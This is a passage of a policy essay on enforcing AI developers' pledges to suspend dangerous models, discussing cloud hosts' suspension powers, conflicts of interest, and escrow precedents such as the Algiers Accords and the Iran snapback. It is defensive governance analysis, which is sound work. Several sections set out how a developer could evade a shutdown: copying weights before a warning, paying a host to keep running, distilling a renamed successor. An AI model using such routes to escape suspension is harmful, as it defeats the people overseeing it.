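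A can also leave the holder in place but make it hard for the holder to get the information it needs. A might answer requests late, move discussions to channels the evaluators cannot read, or deliver more documents than six people could get through. Bad faith would be difficult to prove, and a good contract would not require proof of it. If the holder lacks the records it needs by an agreed date, it should decline to renew A's permission to run.

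Fear of liability affects even an honest and well-informed holder. METR's $71 million in new commitments equals little more than a day of A's sales from the model, so a single lawsuit over a mistaken stop could ruin an organisation of that size. Before any harm occurs, the people a dangerous model might harm will rarely be able to sue over the failure to stop it. A careful lawyer would therefore advise the holder to wait.

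The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers immunity mainly for missing a danger. It bars claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk materialises, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. It does not expressly protect a verifier whose false alarm costs the developer a month of sales. The government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be unsafe, which gives verifiers some reason to be strict. A private pledge should go further than the Act by having A waive any claim over a stop that the holder ordered in good faith, and by having the common fund pay the holder's legal costs as they arise.

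## Cloud hosts as trigger holders

A cloud host, a company that rents out the computers in its data centres, already has the power to halt an AI system, whereas an embedded evaluator would need to be given it. The host controls the servers on which developer A's model runs, its staff can close an account within minutes, and its standard contract lets it suspend customers. It can also survive a lawsuit that would ruin a nonprofit. But it has no duty to use this power on behalf of A's rival B or the public, and it often has a large financial interest in A's success.

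### What hosting contracts allow

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, last updated its customer agreement on 1 June 2026. The agreement lets AWS suspend a customer immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to the service or any third party, could expose somebody to liability, or could be fraudulent. AWS may also suspend a customer for material breach, unpaid bills or insolvency. It can end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with the law or "requests of governmental entities".

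Under its April 2026 terms, Google Cloud gave customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy before suspending them, but it could suspend them immediately to protect its service or other customers, or to obey the law. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that Google widened its grounds for suspension in September to cover more financial and behavioural risks. Microsoft says it will suspend an online service only as far as reasonably necessary, and will give reasonable notice unless it believes it must act immediately.

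These are standard terms. A developer that spends billions with a host has probably negotiated its own contract, and Google's terms expressly allow such a contract to override them, so A's contract may exclude some of these powers.

None of the three sets of terms provides for a suspension pledge. AWS could perhaps treat a model that failed a danger test as a security risk, but A does not breach its contract with AWS merely by breaking a promise to B. The clauses also say that the host *may* suspend, so B has no claim if it doesn't. A pledge would need different terms:

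| AWS's standard term | What a suspension pledge needs |
|---|---|
| AWS may suspend | The host must suspend within an hour of a valid stop notice |
| AWS decides whether it has grounds | A named evaluator's certificate is enough |
| Outsiders get almost no rights under the contract | B and a public representative can enforce the duty |
| AWS can change the terms by posting a new version | Changes need the consent of B and the public representative |
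| AWS pays nothing for failing to suspend | The host pays a fixed sum for each hour of delay |

Banks in the United States already sign agreements of this kind. A lender that takes a bank account as security can make a three-way contract with the borrower and the bank, under which the bank follows the lender's instructions without asking the borrower. A, its host and the trigger holder could sign a similar contract. B could also be a party, but a duty to the public needs a statute or a representative, such as a trust or an agency, because the public cannot sign a contract.

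The new contract should also say what happens to A's files. Google Cloud customers divide their work into projects. When Google suspends a project, it shuts down everything running there and tells the owner how to appeal. After nine months it marks the project for deletion, according to Google Cloud's guidance. A six-month suspension would end before then, but one that lasts until A fixes a fault might not. The deleted files could include the logs that a panel needs to decide whether A forfeits its bond.

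### What a host can see

A host meters its machines to bill for them, so it knows how many chips A rents and how busy they are. It can also measure the power they draw and the volume of data going in and out, though encryption usually stops it from reading that data. From these measurements, the host can infer a good deal about the type of work. Training keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, and they exchange data mostly with one another. Serving customers brings in many short requests from outside, typically more during the working day than at night.

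Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, judged that hosts could probably distinguish large-scale training from large-scale serving and estimate how much computing each used. But they thought a host could not verify the details of a customer's work without looking directly at the customer's code or data. They therefore rated cutting off a single model as not yet possible, though they rated closing an account as highly feasible.

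This limit can make a suspension hard to verify. When A stops its best model, it will probably move customers to an older one on the same chips. Requests will keep arriving and the chips will stay busy, so the host's meters may look much the same whether or not A has kept its promise. A's researchers could also go on using the suspended model in an account otherwise used for ordinary experiments.

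A could keep each model in a separate account so that the host could close one and leave the rest open. An auditor would still have to check that no copy was running in another account. A could also consent to inspections. AWS promises not to access customers' content except to provide the service or obey the law, whereas Google's April terms let it review a customer's data and applications when investigating a possible breach of its acceptable-use policy. Heim and colleagues hoped that "confidential computing" would eventually let customers prove what they were running without exposing the data.

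Hosts know much more about models they sell themselves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's Claude models to their cloud customers. Sales through cloud marketplaces made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The hosts bill these customers, take a fee and pass on the rest, so they could stop selling a suspended model without inspecting anyone's servers.

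### Hosts as intermediary regulators

Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use hosts much as they use banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and help block illegal payments. Hosts would protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer used, verify that customers were following the rules, and cut off those that were not. A regulator could then work through a few large companies, each serving several developers. It could also target particular customers, which is hard with export controls on chips. Hosts could start with mild measures, such as slowing a job until the customer got approval. Heim and colleagues offered this as a concept for debate, and most of their examples concern reporting large training runs.

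Their most useful idea for a suspension pledge is to separate verification from enforcement, so that a host can act on evidence that somebody else has gathered. The host only has to check that the stop notice is genuine and close the account, much as a bank pays on a letter of credit. It doesn't have to judge whether A's model is dangerous.

Little of the wider scheme became law. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for American hosts to identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources their biggest customers used to train or run models. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024,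 though he now wants the state to have emergency shutdown powers.

### Shareholders, suppliers and rivals

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing say that its cloud hosts Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

| Host's tie to the developer | Example | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares | Amazon's and Google's projected stakes in Anthropic are 14.7% and 13.7% | Acts too late |
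| Earns from its usage | Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to AWS through April 2036 | Acts too late |
| Sells its models | Cloud marketplaces account for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue | Acts too late |
| Builds competing models | SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic and develops Grok | Acts too readily |
| Is the developer | Google runs Gemini in its own data centres | Acts too late or never |

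Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which also reports the AWS commitment. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, though later funding rounds have probably diluted that stake. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of generally non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. Amazon therefore cannot use such shares to make Anthropic break a pledge, but it loses as much per share as any other shareholder if a suspension lowers the price.

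The size of a host's stake in A affects whether it would rather trigger a suspension too early or too late. Suppose investors value A at $1 trillion and a suspension reduces that by 10%. A host with 15% of the shares loses $15 billion on paper. If it captures a tenth of A's $10 billion in lost sales with its own model, it gains only $1 billion in revenue, so it will want to act late. With a 1% stake, the loss and the gain are equal, and a host with no stake gains from every false alarm.

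Income from usage has a less obvious effect, because a halt need not cost the host anything at first. AWS's standard terms keep customers liable for their bills during a suspension, and a long-term minimum commitment may do the same. A host has more reason to worry that a long halt will leave the developer unable to pay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its funds on hand at $131 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. Anthropic could probably get through six months without its best model, but its hosts might worry about how many customers would return.

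Financing terms can add to the pressure. Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A developer that missed such a target because of a suspension could lose the funding as well as the sales, so it would gain more by breaking its pledge. The funder should agree in advance to pause the targets while the model is off.

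SpaceX has a more direct reason to cut off computing too readily, because Anthropic is its rival. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, but either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to a CNBC report relayed by Your AI Reference (2026). SpaceX could therefore stop supplying Anthropic without any finding of danger, though it would give up $15 billion a year.

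In June 2026 Amazon was involved in the suspension of two Anthropic models. According to media reports described in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), Amazon researchers found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities from Claude Fable 5 by rephrasing a question, and the company took the finding to the White House. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and on 12 June Anthropic announced it was taking both offline. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said rival models could produce the same information. Dozens of security executives signed a letter defending the capability as normal. The government later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

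Amazon may have been sincerely alarmed, and according to some reports it told Anthropic first. One analyst suspected that it acted out of rivalry, because it sells competing models. Amazon reported the flaw despite its large stake in Anthropic, so ownership does not always make a host slow to act. But outsiders could not tell whether Amazon was giving an honest warning or attacking a competitor. If a host with a rival model also decided when to stop A, every stop would raise the same suspicion. That is a good reason to leave the decision to an evaluator.

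### Three real cut-offs

Amazon Web Services (AWS) stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, days after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. AWS said it had reported 98 posts inciting violence over several weeks and that Parler could not deal with such material reliably. It gave notice on 9 January and suspended the account around midnight the next day. Parler sued, arguing that AWS owed it 30 days' notice and had acted to help Twitter. On 21 January a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, noting that the contract allowed immediate suspension for a breach and that there was little evidence AWS had conspired with Twitter. Parler returned on 15 February with a smaller host.

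This case is encouraging for trigger holders because AWS acted within about a day of giving notice and its decision survived an early court challenge. But AWS had tolerated the posts for weeks, and it acted during intense national attention. A failed danger test might attract much less attention, so the host should not be free to wait for a public outcry.

On 22 July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, four days after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara said that it had paid for the services and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before any ruling. A company that operates in many countries can face conflicting demands from them. This cut-off lasted about eight days, but a suspension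 pledge may need a host to maintain one for six months despite such demands.

The third customer was Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but a review it announced in May had found no evidence of a breach. Microsoft opened a new review and on 25 September said it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

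Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content. It relied on its own business records, including how much storage the unit used in the Netherlands, and these supported parts of the Guardian's account. Usage data can therefore confirm a suspicion, but Microsoft needed journalists with inside sources to tell it what to look for. The 50 days between the report and the cut-off also gave the unit time to leave. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August and planned to use AWS instead.

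### Moving the work elsewhere

A could move its weights even more easily. If they take up two terabytes, an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second data-centre link can copy them in about 27 minutes. A 24-hour warning from the host leaves plenty of time for that, so the holder should control the decryption key before anyone sends a warning. Finding enough spare chips elsewhere to serve millions of customers is much harder, unless A has arranged this in advance.

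Large developers already use several hosts. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says Anthropic has deliberately spread its computing across AWS, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. It has good commercial reasons to do so, but this leaves "no single plug to pull," as Axios puts it, because no one host can halt its models.

Suppose A divides its chips equally among four hosts, and each independently obeys a stop notice with probability 0.9. The chance that all four obey is about 66%. One disobedient host could be enough to defeat the suspension, because it would leave a quarter of A's chips running, and serving customers took only 19% of a developer's computing in Larsen and Dean's illustration. A could move its other work off those chips and continue to serve all its customers.

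The major hosts could close some of these routes if they all promised to obey the same evaluator's stop notice, refuse A extra capacity during the suspension, and tell the auditor how many chips A rents. Heim and colleagues similarly wanted standard reports from all hosts so that developers could not avoid the rules by splitting their work between hosts. As with a shared auditor, separate contracts with the trigger holder would probably be legally safer than a pact among the hosts, especially if A had consented to the terms beforehand.

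A could pay a host that signed to keep the model running. If running the model through a six-month suspension would bring in $10 billion, A could offer the host half. If the chance of forfeiture for an open restart is 0.9, each host would need about $5.6 billion at risk to make that offer unattractive. Hosts that never signed would have nothing at risk. Using the same 19% figure, they could serve about half of A's customers if they held 10% of its chips.

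A could ignore a stop notice in a private data centre that it runs itself. A large one takes a year or more to build, so A would have to start building one before the trigger. The holder could insist on controlling the key at every site A owns, and could ask A's chip suppliers to sign as well. Rijo reports that Broadcom's $42 billion of notes cover chip rent for Anthropic, so even outside the big clouds a developer may depend on somebody else's equipment. Google is both host and developer, so a promise to suspend its own account would add nothing to its original pledge. Google would have to give an outsider control of its key or network.

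A host abroad may have no reason to sign, particularly if its government wants A's business. Heim and colleagues warned that their scheme needed several countries to adopt it, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Without such adoption, a joint undertaking would work best against A openly restarting the system for millions of customers, which needs more chips than most small hosts can spare. It would do much less to prevent secret use by A's own researchers, who need only a small cluster.

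## Escrow and triggers between states

If a company breaks its pledge, an evaluator can certify the breach, a bank can pay, and a court can make both do what they promised. A state can interfere with each of these steps by ordering its banks not to pay, changing the law that protects the evaluator, or claiming immunity in foreign courts. During the hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981, for example, US Treasury rules kept Iran from collecting on many standby letters of credit that American companies had arranged, even though the banks had promised to pay on documents alone.

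Two states can still make credible promises to each other, but they have to rely on assets the pledgor no longer controls or on penalties that other states will carry out. The sums may also be much larger than for one company. Suppose the United States and China each promise to suspend their most capable systems for six months after an agreed danger finding, and each has four developers the size of A. The suspension would cost each country $40 billion in sales. If secret use has only a 20% chance of leading to forfeiture and a breach carries no other penalty, each state would have to deposit $200 billion, or more if the systems have military value.

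### A promise not to attack

Patell and Guest examine escrow between states in detail, but for a promise other than suspension. They consider a future in which the United States gets so far ahead of its rivals in AI that it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lasting ability to get its way in every field. They doubt that anyone knows whether this is possible. But a rival that feared this outcome might start a war to prevent it, so the United States might want to promise never to use AI to threaten another country's survival. Unlike a suspension pledge, this promise would not require the United States to switch off its AI.

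They describe a power shift problem, in which a penalty has to deter the United States after it has become much stronger, when today's sums and allies may matter far less to it. They also describe a type shift problem, in which its intentions may change after it makes a promise, because voters elect a more aggressive government or the same leaders become more ambitious once domination is within reach. Publicity does not help much with either problem, because Americans may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if their country gains.

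In a simple game, the stronger state deposits a sum, and its rival then decides whether to attack or wait. If the rival waits, the stronger state gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. An aggressive government holds back only if the deposit is at least as large as its gain from exploiting the advantage. The same is true of a company's bond when detection is certain and a breach does the company no other harm.

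In the basic version of the game, even an aggressive government would rather pay the deposit than be attacked, so paying it does not reveal whether a government is aggressive. A large enough deposit works by making both kinds of government behave. In the commercial case, by contrast, a developer that plans to cheat can decline to sign.

A possible change in a government's intentions matters because its rival has to act before it knows who will be in charge. If the rival would lose W from war and L from domination, it waits only while the chance of domination is at most W/L. When domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival attacks if that chance is above 10%. China would face a similar choice during a joint suspension, with W as the loss from ending the agreement now and L as the loss from staying stopped while the United States secretly restarted. The chance of a change in intentions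 matters less if the deposit is large enough to keep even an aggressive government to the agreement.

### Three difficulties with escrow

A state could wait for its deposit to be returned, just as a company could if its bond came back on a fixed date. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something that the owner can keep using, so that the holder never has to return it. Alternatively, the holder could return the deposit long after the United States reached an agreed level of AI capability, which would give its rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

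Choosing the amount is also hard. A deposit large enough to deter an aggressive government may be politically impossible, and the power shift may later make it too small. The deposit could grow with the economy or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But it seems very unlikely that a government would give up a decisive advantage to recover such artefacts.

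Finally, a state strong enough to dominate its rivals might be strong enough to take the deposit back by force. Patell and Guest suggest a partial answer: the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it saw an attack begin. The aggressor would then have to strike its victim and the holder at the same time, which is harder than striking the victim alone.

### Chips abroad and automatic penalties

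They find AI chips the most promising asset for indefinite escrow. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely for training or running models. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

For a suspension pledge, these chips would serve as both a bond and a means of enforcement, because the host could cut the power and stop any model running on them. But the United States could still run the model at home, so most of the deterrent would come from the value of the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives prices for Nvidia's H100 that put the cost of a million such chips at about $31 billion in 2025. If chips lose 30% of their value each year, that deposit would be worth less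 than $11 billion after three years, so the owner would have to keep replacing them.

The host might also try to steal the models. Harack and colleagues note that experts do not believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a capable state. They suggest that rival states develop verification equipment together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear weapons, or publish the designs and pay outsiders to find flaws. Either approach would take years, and the United States would be handing over its hardware in the meantime.

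Under automatic degradation, a mechanism would lock or damage important American assets if credible evidence showed that the United States had struck first, so no outside holder would be needed. Patell and Guest's simplest example is a switch that cuts power to military data centres when it detects an American first strike. Negotiators would have to decide how long the lock lasts and whether anyone can override it. An override might let a powerful state escape the penalty, but without one a false alarm could be disastrous. An enemy could also fake the evidence, and the United States could build new systems without the switch.

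To enforce a suspension, the mechanism might lock a country's other large data centres for a month after an inspector found the suspended model running. Much of this severe penalty would fall on hospitals and businesses that had nothing to do with the breach. A government might therefore refuse to install the lock, or other governments might doubt that anyone would let it operate.

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such mechanisms today, and they are not sure it should. They are more hopeful about combining several weaker measures when rivals are uncertain about American intentions, because a modest increase in trust might then prevent a war.

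Their problems carry over to suspension to different degrees:

| Problem | Promise not to use AI against rivals | Promise to suspend AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Power shift | Severe, because the state can keep gaining power while it keeps its promise | Weaker while the systems are off, but severe if the state runs them secretly |
| Type shift | A new government may want to attack | A new government may want to restart, and can do so quickly |
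| Returning the deposit | No natural date | After the suspension ends and inspectors have had time to find earlier breaches |
| Size of the deposit | Must outweigh the gains from domination | Must outweigh lost sales and any military value, allowing for undetected breaches |
| Taking the deposit back | By force, during an attack | More probably by putting pressure on the holder |
| Detecting a breach | Usually easy once an attack has begun | Hard if only the state's own researchers use the system |

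Detection is the most important difference. Patell and Guest can reasonably assume that a country will notice when its rival tries to destroy it, but China might never learn that an American laboratory had used a suspended model for its research. An escrow for suspension therefore depends much more on inspectors.

### The Algiers Accords

Hostile states have successfully used escrow before. Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and ten days later the United States froze Iran's assets. Neither government wanted to give up its leverage before the other did. Algeria acted as intermediary, and the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) set out an exchange:

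1. The United States would place Iranian cash, gold and securities worth $7.955 billion in escrow, in the name of Algeria's central bank.
2. The central bank would tell the governments that the assets had arrived, and Iran would then have to let the 52 remaining hostages leave immediately.
3. Algeria would certify that they had left safely.
4. The central bank would order the release of the assets. Of the total, $3.667 billion would repay bank loans, $1.418 billion would stay in escrow to cover other bank debts and disputes, and the remaining $2.87 billion would go to Iran.

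The assets moved to an account at the Bank of England on 20 January 1981, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986), and the hostages left Iran the same day.

Until Algeria certified the hostages' departure, either side could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If the United States gave notice but Algeria certified the departure within those 72 hours, Iran would still receive the benefit of the assets. If the 72 hours passed without a certificate, or if Iran withdrew, the assets would return to the United States. Neither government could therefore end up with both the hostages and the money by withdrawing.

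This is good evidence that a third country can hold assets between enemies, but Algeria had a much easier task than the holder of a suspension bond would have. Algeria had to confirm that 52 people had left a country, which took hours and was impossible to hide. The holder of a suspension bond would have to keep a state's money for months while somebody checked that a computer program was not running. The money Algeria held also belonged to Iran already, so the United States gave up leverage rather than its own wealth.

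A second part of the accords is closer to a long-term bond. A new tribunal in The Hague would decide Americans' claims against Iran. To make sure that Iran paid, the parties put $1 billion of its assets in a security account. Iran had to top up the account promptly whenever the balance fell below $500 million, until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award.

According to a July 1981 diplomatic note on wetten.overheid.nl (1981), the Dutch central bank agreed, with the Dutch government's consent, to manage the bank that held the account. The parties could sue the account-holding bank only in Amsterdam, and the tribunal could not take away that bank's rights under the agreement. A holder of suspension bonds would want similar protection, since either government might otherwise sue it in a friendly court at home.

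Iran topped up the account for years but stopped after the balance fell to about $254 million in November 1992. The United States complained to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in September 1993. Iran argued that the remaining private claims were worth no more than $62 million before interest, so the account already held enough. More than seven years after the complaint, in *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000), the judges found Iran in breach but refused to order it to pay, saying they expected it to comply.

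The account still largely served its purpose, and Iran could point out that it had covered every award in full. But money already in the account proved more reliable than a promise to add to it. A state's suspension bond should therefore not depend on a tribunal to enforce top-ups. The bank could instead pay out the balance if it stayed too low for 30 days. That would deter a state from missing a top-up while the balance was large, but less so as it shrank.

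### The Iran snapback

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United Nations Security Council lifted sanctions. The Council's Resolution 2231 included a procedure, known as the snapback, for restoring them automatically. Any country in the agreement could start it by reporting that Iran had seriously failed to meet its commitments, and the sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted.

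The snapback reversed the effect of the veto. Any permanent member of the Security Council can block a resolution, so Russia or China could have stopped an ordinary resolution imposing new sanctions. Under the snapback, Britain, France or the United States could block a resolution to keep sanctions lifted. Patell and Guest cite the procedure as a precedent for automatic degradation, although it still relied on one government to make the first complaint and on others to apply the sanctions.

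The first dispute was over who could trigger the snapback. The United States left the agreement in May 2018 but tried to use the snapback in August 2020, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Most Council members disagreed and acted as though the sanctions had not returned.

Britain, France and Germany had a better claim to be participants when they started the procedure on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had been exceeding the agreement's limits for years and had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The three countries offered to delay the snapback if Iran let inspectors return fully, accounted for this uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They did not think Iran had met these conditions.

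On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also received four votes. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 28 September, three weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire.

Iran, Russia and China called the snapback invalid. They argued that the European countries had broken the agreement themselves, including by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in 2023, and had not properly completed its dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had begun that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches were much more serious. The European Union and Britain restored their sanctions. Russia and China refused to recognise the UN sanctions, and in October they joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had ended.

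The procedure worked as intended inside the Council, because Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions, but it could not make them apply the sanctions afterwards. A cash deposit would have an advantage here, because a bank that already held the money could pay it out without help from any government that disputed the decision. But the bank would need to know whose certificate to obey. Otherwise, the two sides would give it contradictory instructions.

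A suspension agreement should name the states that can file complaints and specify what happens if one of them leaves. It should also specify whether a state accused of a breach can file a complaint against another state. Otherwise, the first response to any complaint will be a counter-accusation. It makes sense to let one state start a short halt on its own, because waiting for the others to agree could take months. But an evaluator should decide whether a state forfeits a $200 billion deposit, because a rival with the power to decide that alone would be far too tempted to abuse it.

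The snapback also shows that a penalty can end the inspections it relies on. After the sanctions returned, Iran said a recent agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, no longer applied. A state that had just lost its entire deposit would have little reason to keep admitting inspectors. Taking the deposit in stages would leave the state with part of it still at risk.

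### Six billion dollars in Qatar

In September 2023 the United States and Iran exchanged five prisoners each. As part of the deal, about $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue moved from South Korea, where sanctions had kept Iran from using it, to accounts in Qatar. Iran could spend it only on food, medicine and other humanitarian goods, under the supervision of the US Treasury.

The prisoners went home on 18 September. On 7 October Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel. Members of both parties in Congress then demanded that the administration block the money. On 12 October the deputy Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, told House Democrats that the United States and Qatar had agreed that Iran would not get access to it for the time being. US officials said that Iran had not yet spent any of the money. Iran's mission to the UN insisted that the United States could not go back on the deal.

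Qatar did not necessarily break the written terms, which gave the United States a say over individual payments. But the published purpose of the accounts was humanitarian trade, and Hamas's attack was unrelated to whether Iran had released the prisoners. Iran had already released them and had nothing left to withhold. Qatar had strong reasons to agree with Washington, because it hosts the largest American military base in the Middle East and its banks depend on access to dollars.

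Algeria faced less of a test in 1981 because it held the assets for less than a day and could release them without American approval. A suspension bond would have to stay with the holder for months or years. During that time, a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan or trade, could give a powerful state a reason to demand the money. The agreement should forbid the holder from considering unrelated events and should not make individual payments subject to either government's approval. Even then, the terms would work only if the holder kept to them under direct pressure from a president.

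### Who could hold a device between the United States and China

A neutral state is the obvious choice, though few states are independent of both powers. Switzerland's banks need dollars, and Singapore trades heavily with both countries. A state that depends on both powers may be a better choice than one that depends on only one, because neither power can easily demand a favour without provoking the other. But its government would also have a reason to postpone every difficult decision.

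Several states could share the decision to order a forfeiture. Suppose each of three states would order a justified forfeiture with probability 0.7. If they decided independently and the bank obeyed any two of them, the forfeiture would happen about 78% of the time. If each state instead held a third of the deposit and decided on it separately, the pledgor would still forfeit 70% of the money on average. Under either arrangement, the government of the country where a bank holds the money could block the forfeiture.

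The international bodies that might seem more impartial each have limitations. The United States and China can both veto Security Council decisions, so the Council could enforce a pledge against them only under a reversed rule like the snapback's. An agency like the IAEA could inspect data centres and certify breaches, but it would need a separate bank to hold the deposits. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel already holds money and gold for central banks, and its legal immunities protect those deposits from many court claims. But these immunities do not ensure that the bank will question an order given under duress. In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, it carried out such an order to transfer Czechoslovak gold to Germany's central bank.

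The two powers could also hold each other's assets, as they already do to some extent. China held roughly $700 billion of US government debt in 2025, which the United States could freeze, and American companies own factories in China. This arrangement doesn't rely on a neutral country that might be invaded. But the power that held the assets could accuse the other of a breach, rule on the accusation itself, and keep the money. After Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves in 2022, China is unlikely to welcome a plan that puts more of its wealth under American control.

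Neither country would give the other a switch that could turn off its AI systems, because the other might first use it at the start of a war. A joint permission that expired each month would be less one-sided. Both countries' most capable systems would stop unless both governments renewed it, so a government that refused would lose its own systems too. This would still favour whichever country depended less on AI, and it would work only if each could verify that the other's systems had stopped.

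The most practical financial arrangement is probably a modest deposit in a third country, which several states could order paid out after a report from joint inspectors. This would suit a promise to withdraw a named model from public service, because outsiders can easily check whether it has been kept. It would be much less convincing for a promise about secret military use, where the gain from breaking it could exceed any deposit and inspectors would probably see least.

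### Proposals and talks

Some current proposals would create parts of this arrangement. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the United States and China to lead an agreement governed by an Executive Council. The two countries would be the council's only initial members. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would require any group of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips to be in a monitored facility. A state that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, then economic sanctions and possibly action to disrupt its AI projects.

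Their agreement deliberately lets people keep using existing AI, so it is mainly a limit on training rather than a suspension pledge. They warn that if a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe already exists, governments will also have to control its use, with more invasive measures. The monitored facilities could help, because inspectors there would already be checking whether chips are training new models or running old ones. But if two powers govern an agreement together, there may be no one above them to settle their disputes.

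*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, August 2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of computing use, question staff, and check that kill switches work, but they would not run the companies' systems themselves. The paper argues that this needs no new technology and would reveal few secrets that the other state could not already steal.

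That last argument may not persuade a company that has spent billions on security, or a government that uses the same models for intelligence work. But the inspectors would give each state much better evidence that the other had stopped, which could greatly reduce the deposits required. If the chance of forfeiture rose from 20% to 80%, the deposit in the earlier example would fall from $200 billion to $50 billion. The states would still need a holder to act on the inspectors' findings.

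Official talks have not gone nearly as far. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in September 2026 (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Later that week they agreed to continue it and to create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Before a further summit in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

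None of these announcements includes a deposit, an outside holder or a promise to suspend a system. The two governments could eventually use the incident channel to send a suspension notice, much as the Algerian central bank notified Iran that it was time to release the hostages. First, they would have to agree on what counts as an incident, whose report is enough to establish one, and which systems must then stop.

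## Ways to escape a pledge without openly breaking it

Companies also struggle to agree on which systems must stop, and a loose definition gives developer A a lawful way to keep earning. A might run nearly the same model under a new name, agree with its rival B to drop the pledge, or persuade a judge to delay the suspension. Such lawful escapes can defeat financial penalties, shutdown authority and automatic terms alike, because nobody can certify a breach if A has not broken its promise. Getting a bond reimbursed, gaming a test or using a spare cloud host gets around only one of these safeguards at a time.

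The $16 billion bond was calculated using a 0.5 chance of forfeiture. If A has a 0.2 chance of finding a lawful way out of the pledge, the chance of forfeiture falls to 0.4 and the bond must rise to $21 billion. If A is certain to find one, no bond is large enough.

### New names, successors and other owners

A digital fingerprint of the weights shows when a model has only been renamed, but changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different fingerprint. A could train the suspended model for one more day and truthfully call the result a new model. It could also train a smaller model to imitate the suspended one's answers (distillation). If the successor kept 90% of the sales, A would earn $9 billion while formally obeying the suspension.

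Alaga and Schuett suggest judging whether two models are similar by their architecture, size, training data or training compute. A developer can change any of these and leave the danger in place. It is harder to disguise that one model was derived from another, so the pledge could cover every model that started from the suspended weights or learned from the suspended model's outputs. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes similar orders from American regulators, which made two companies destroy improperly collected data and the models they had built with it. One of the companies, WW International, had collected personal information from children under 13 through its Kurbo programme.

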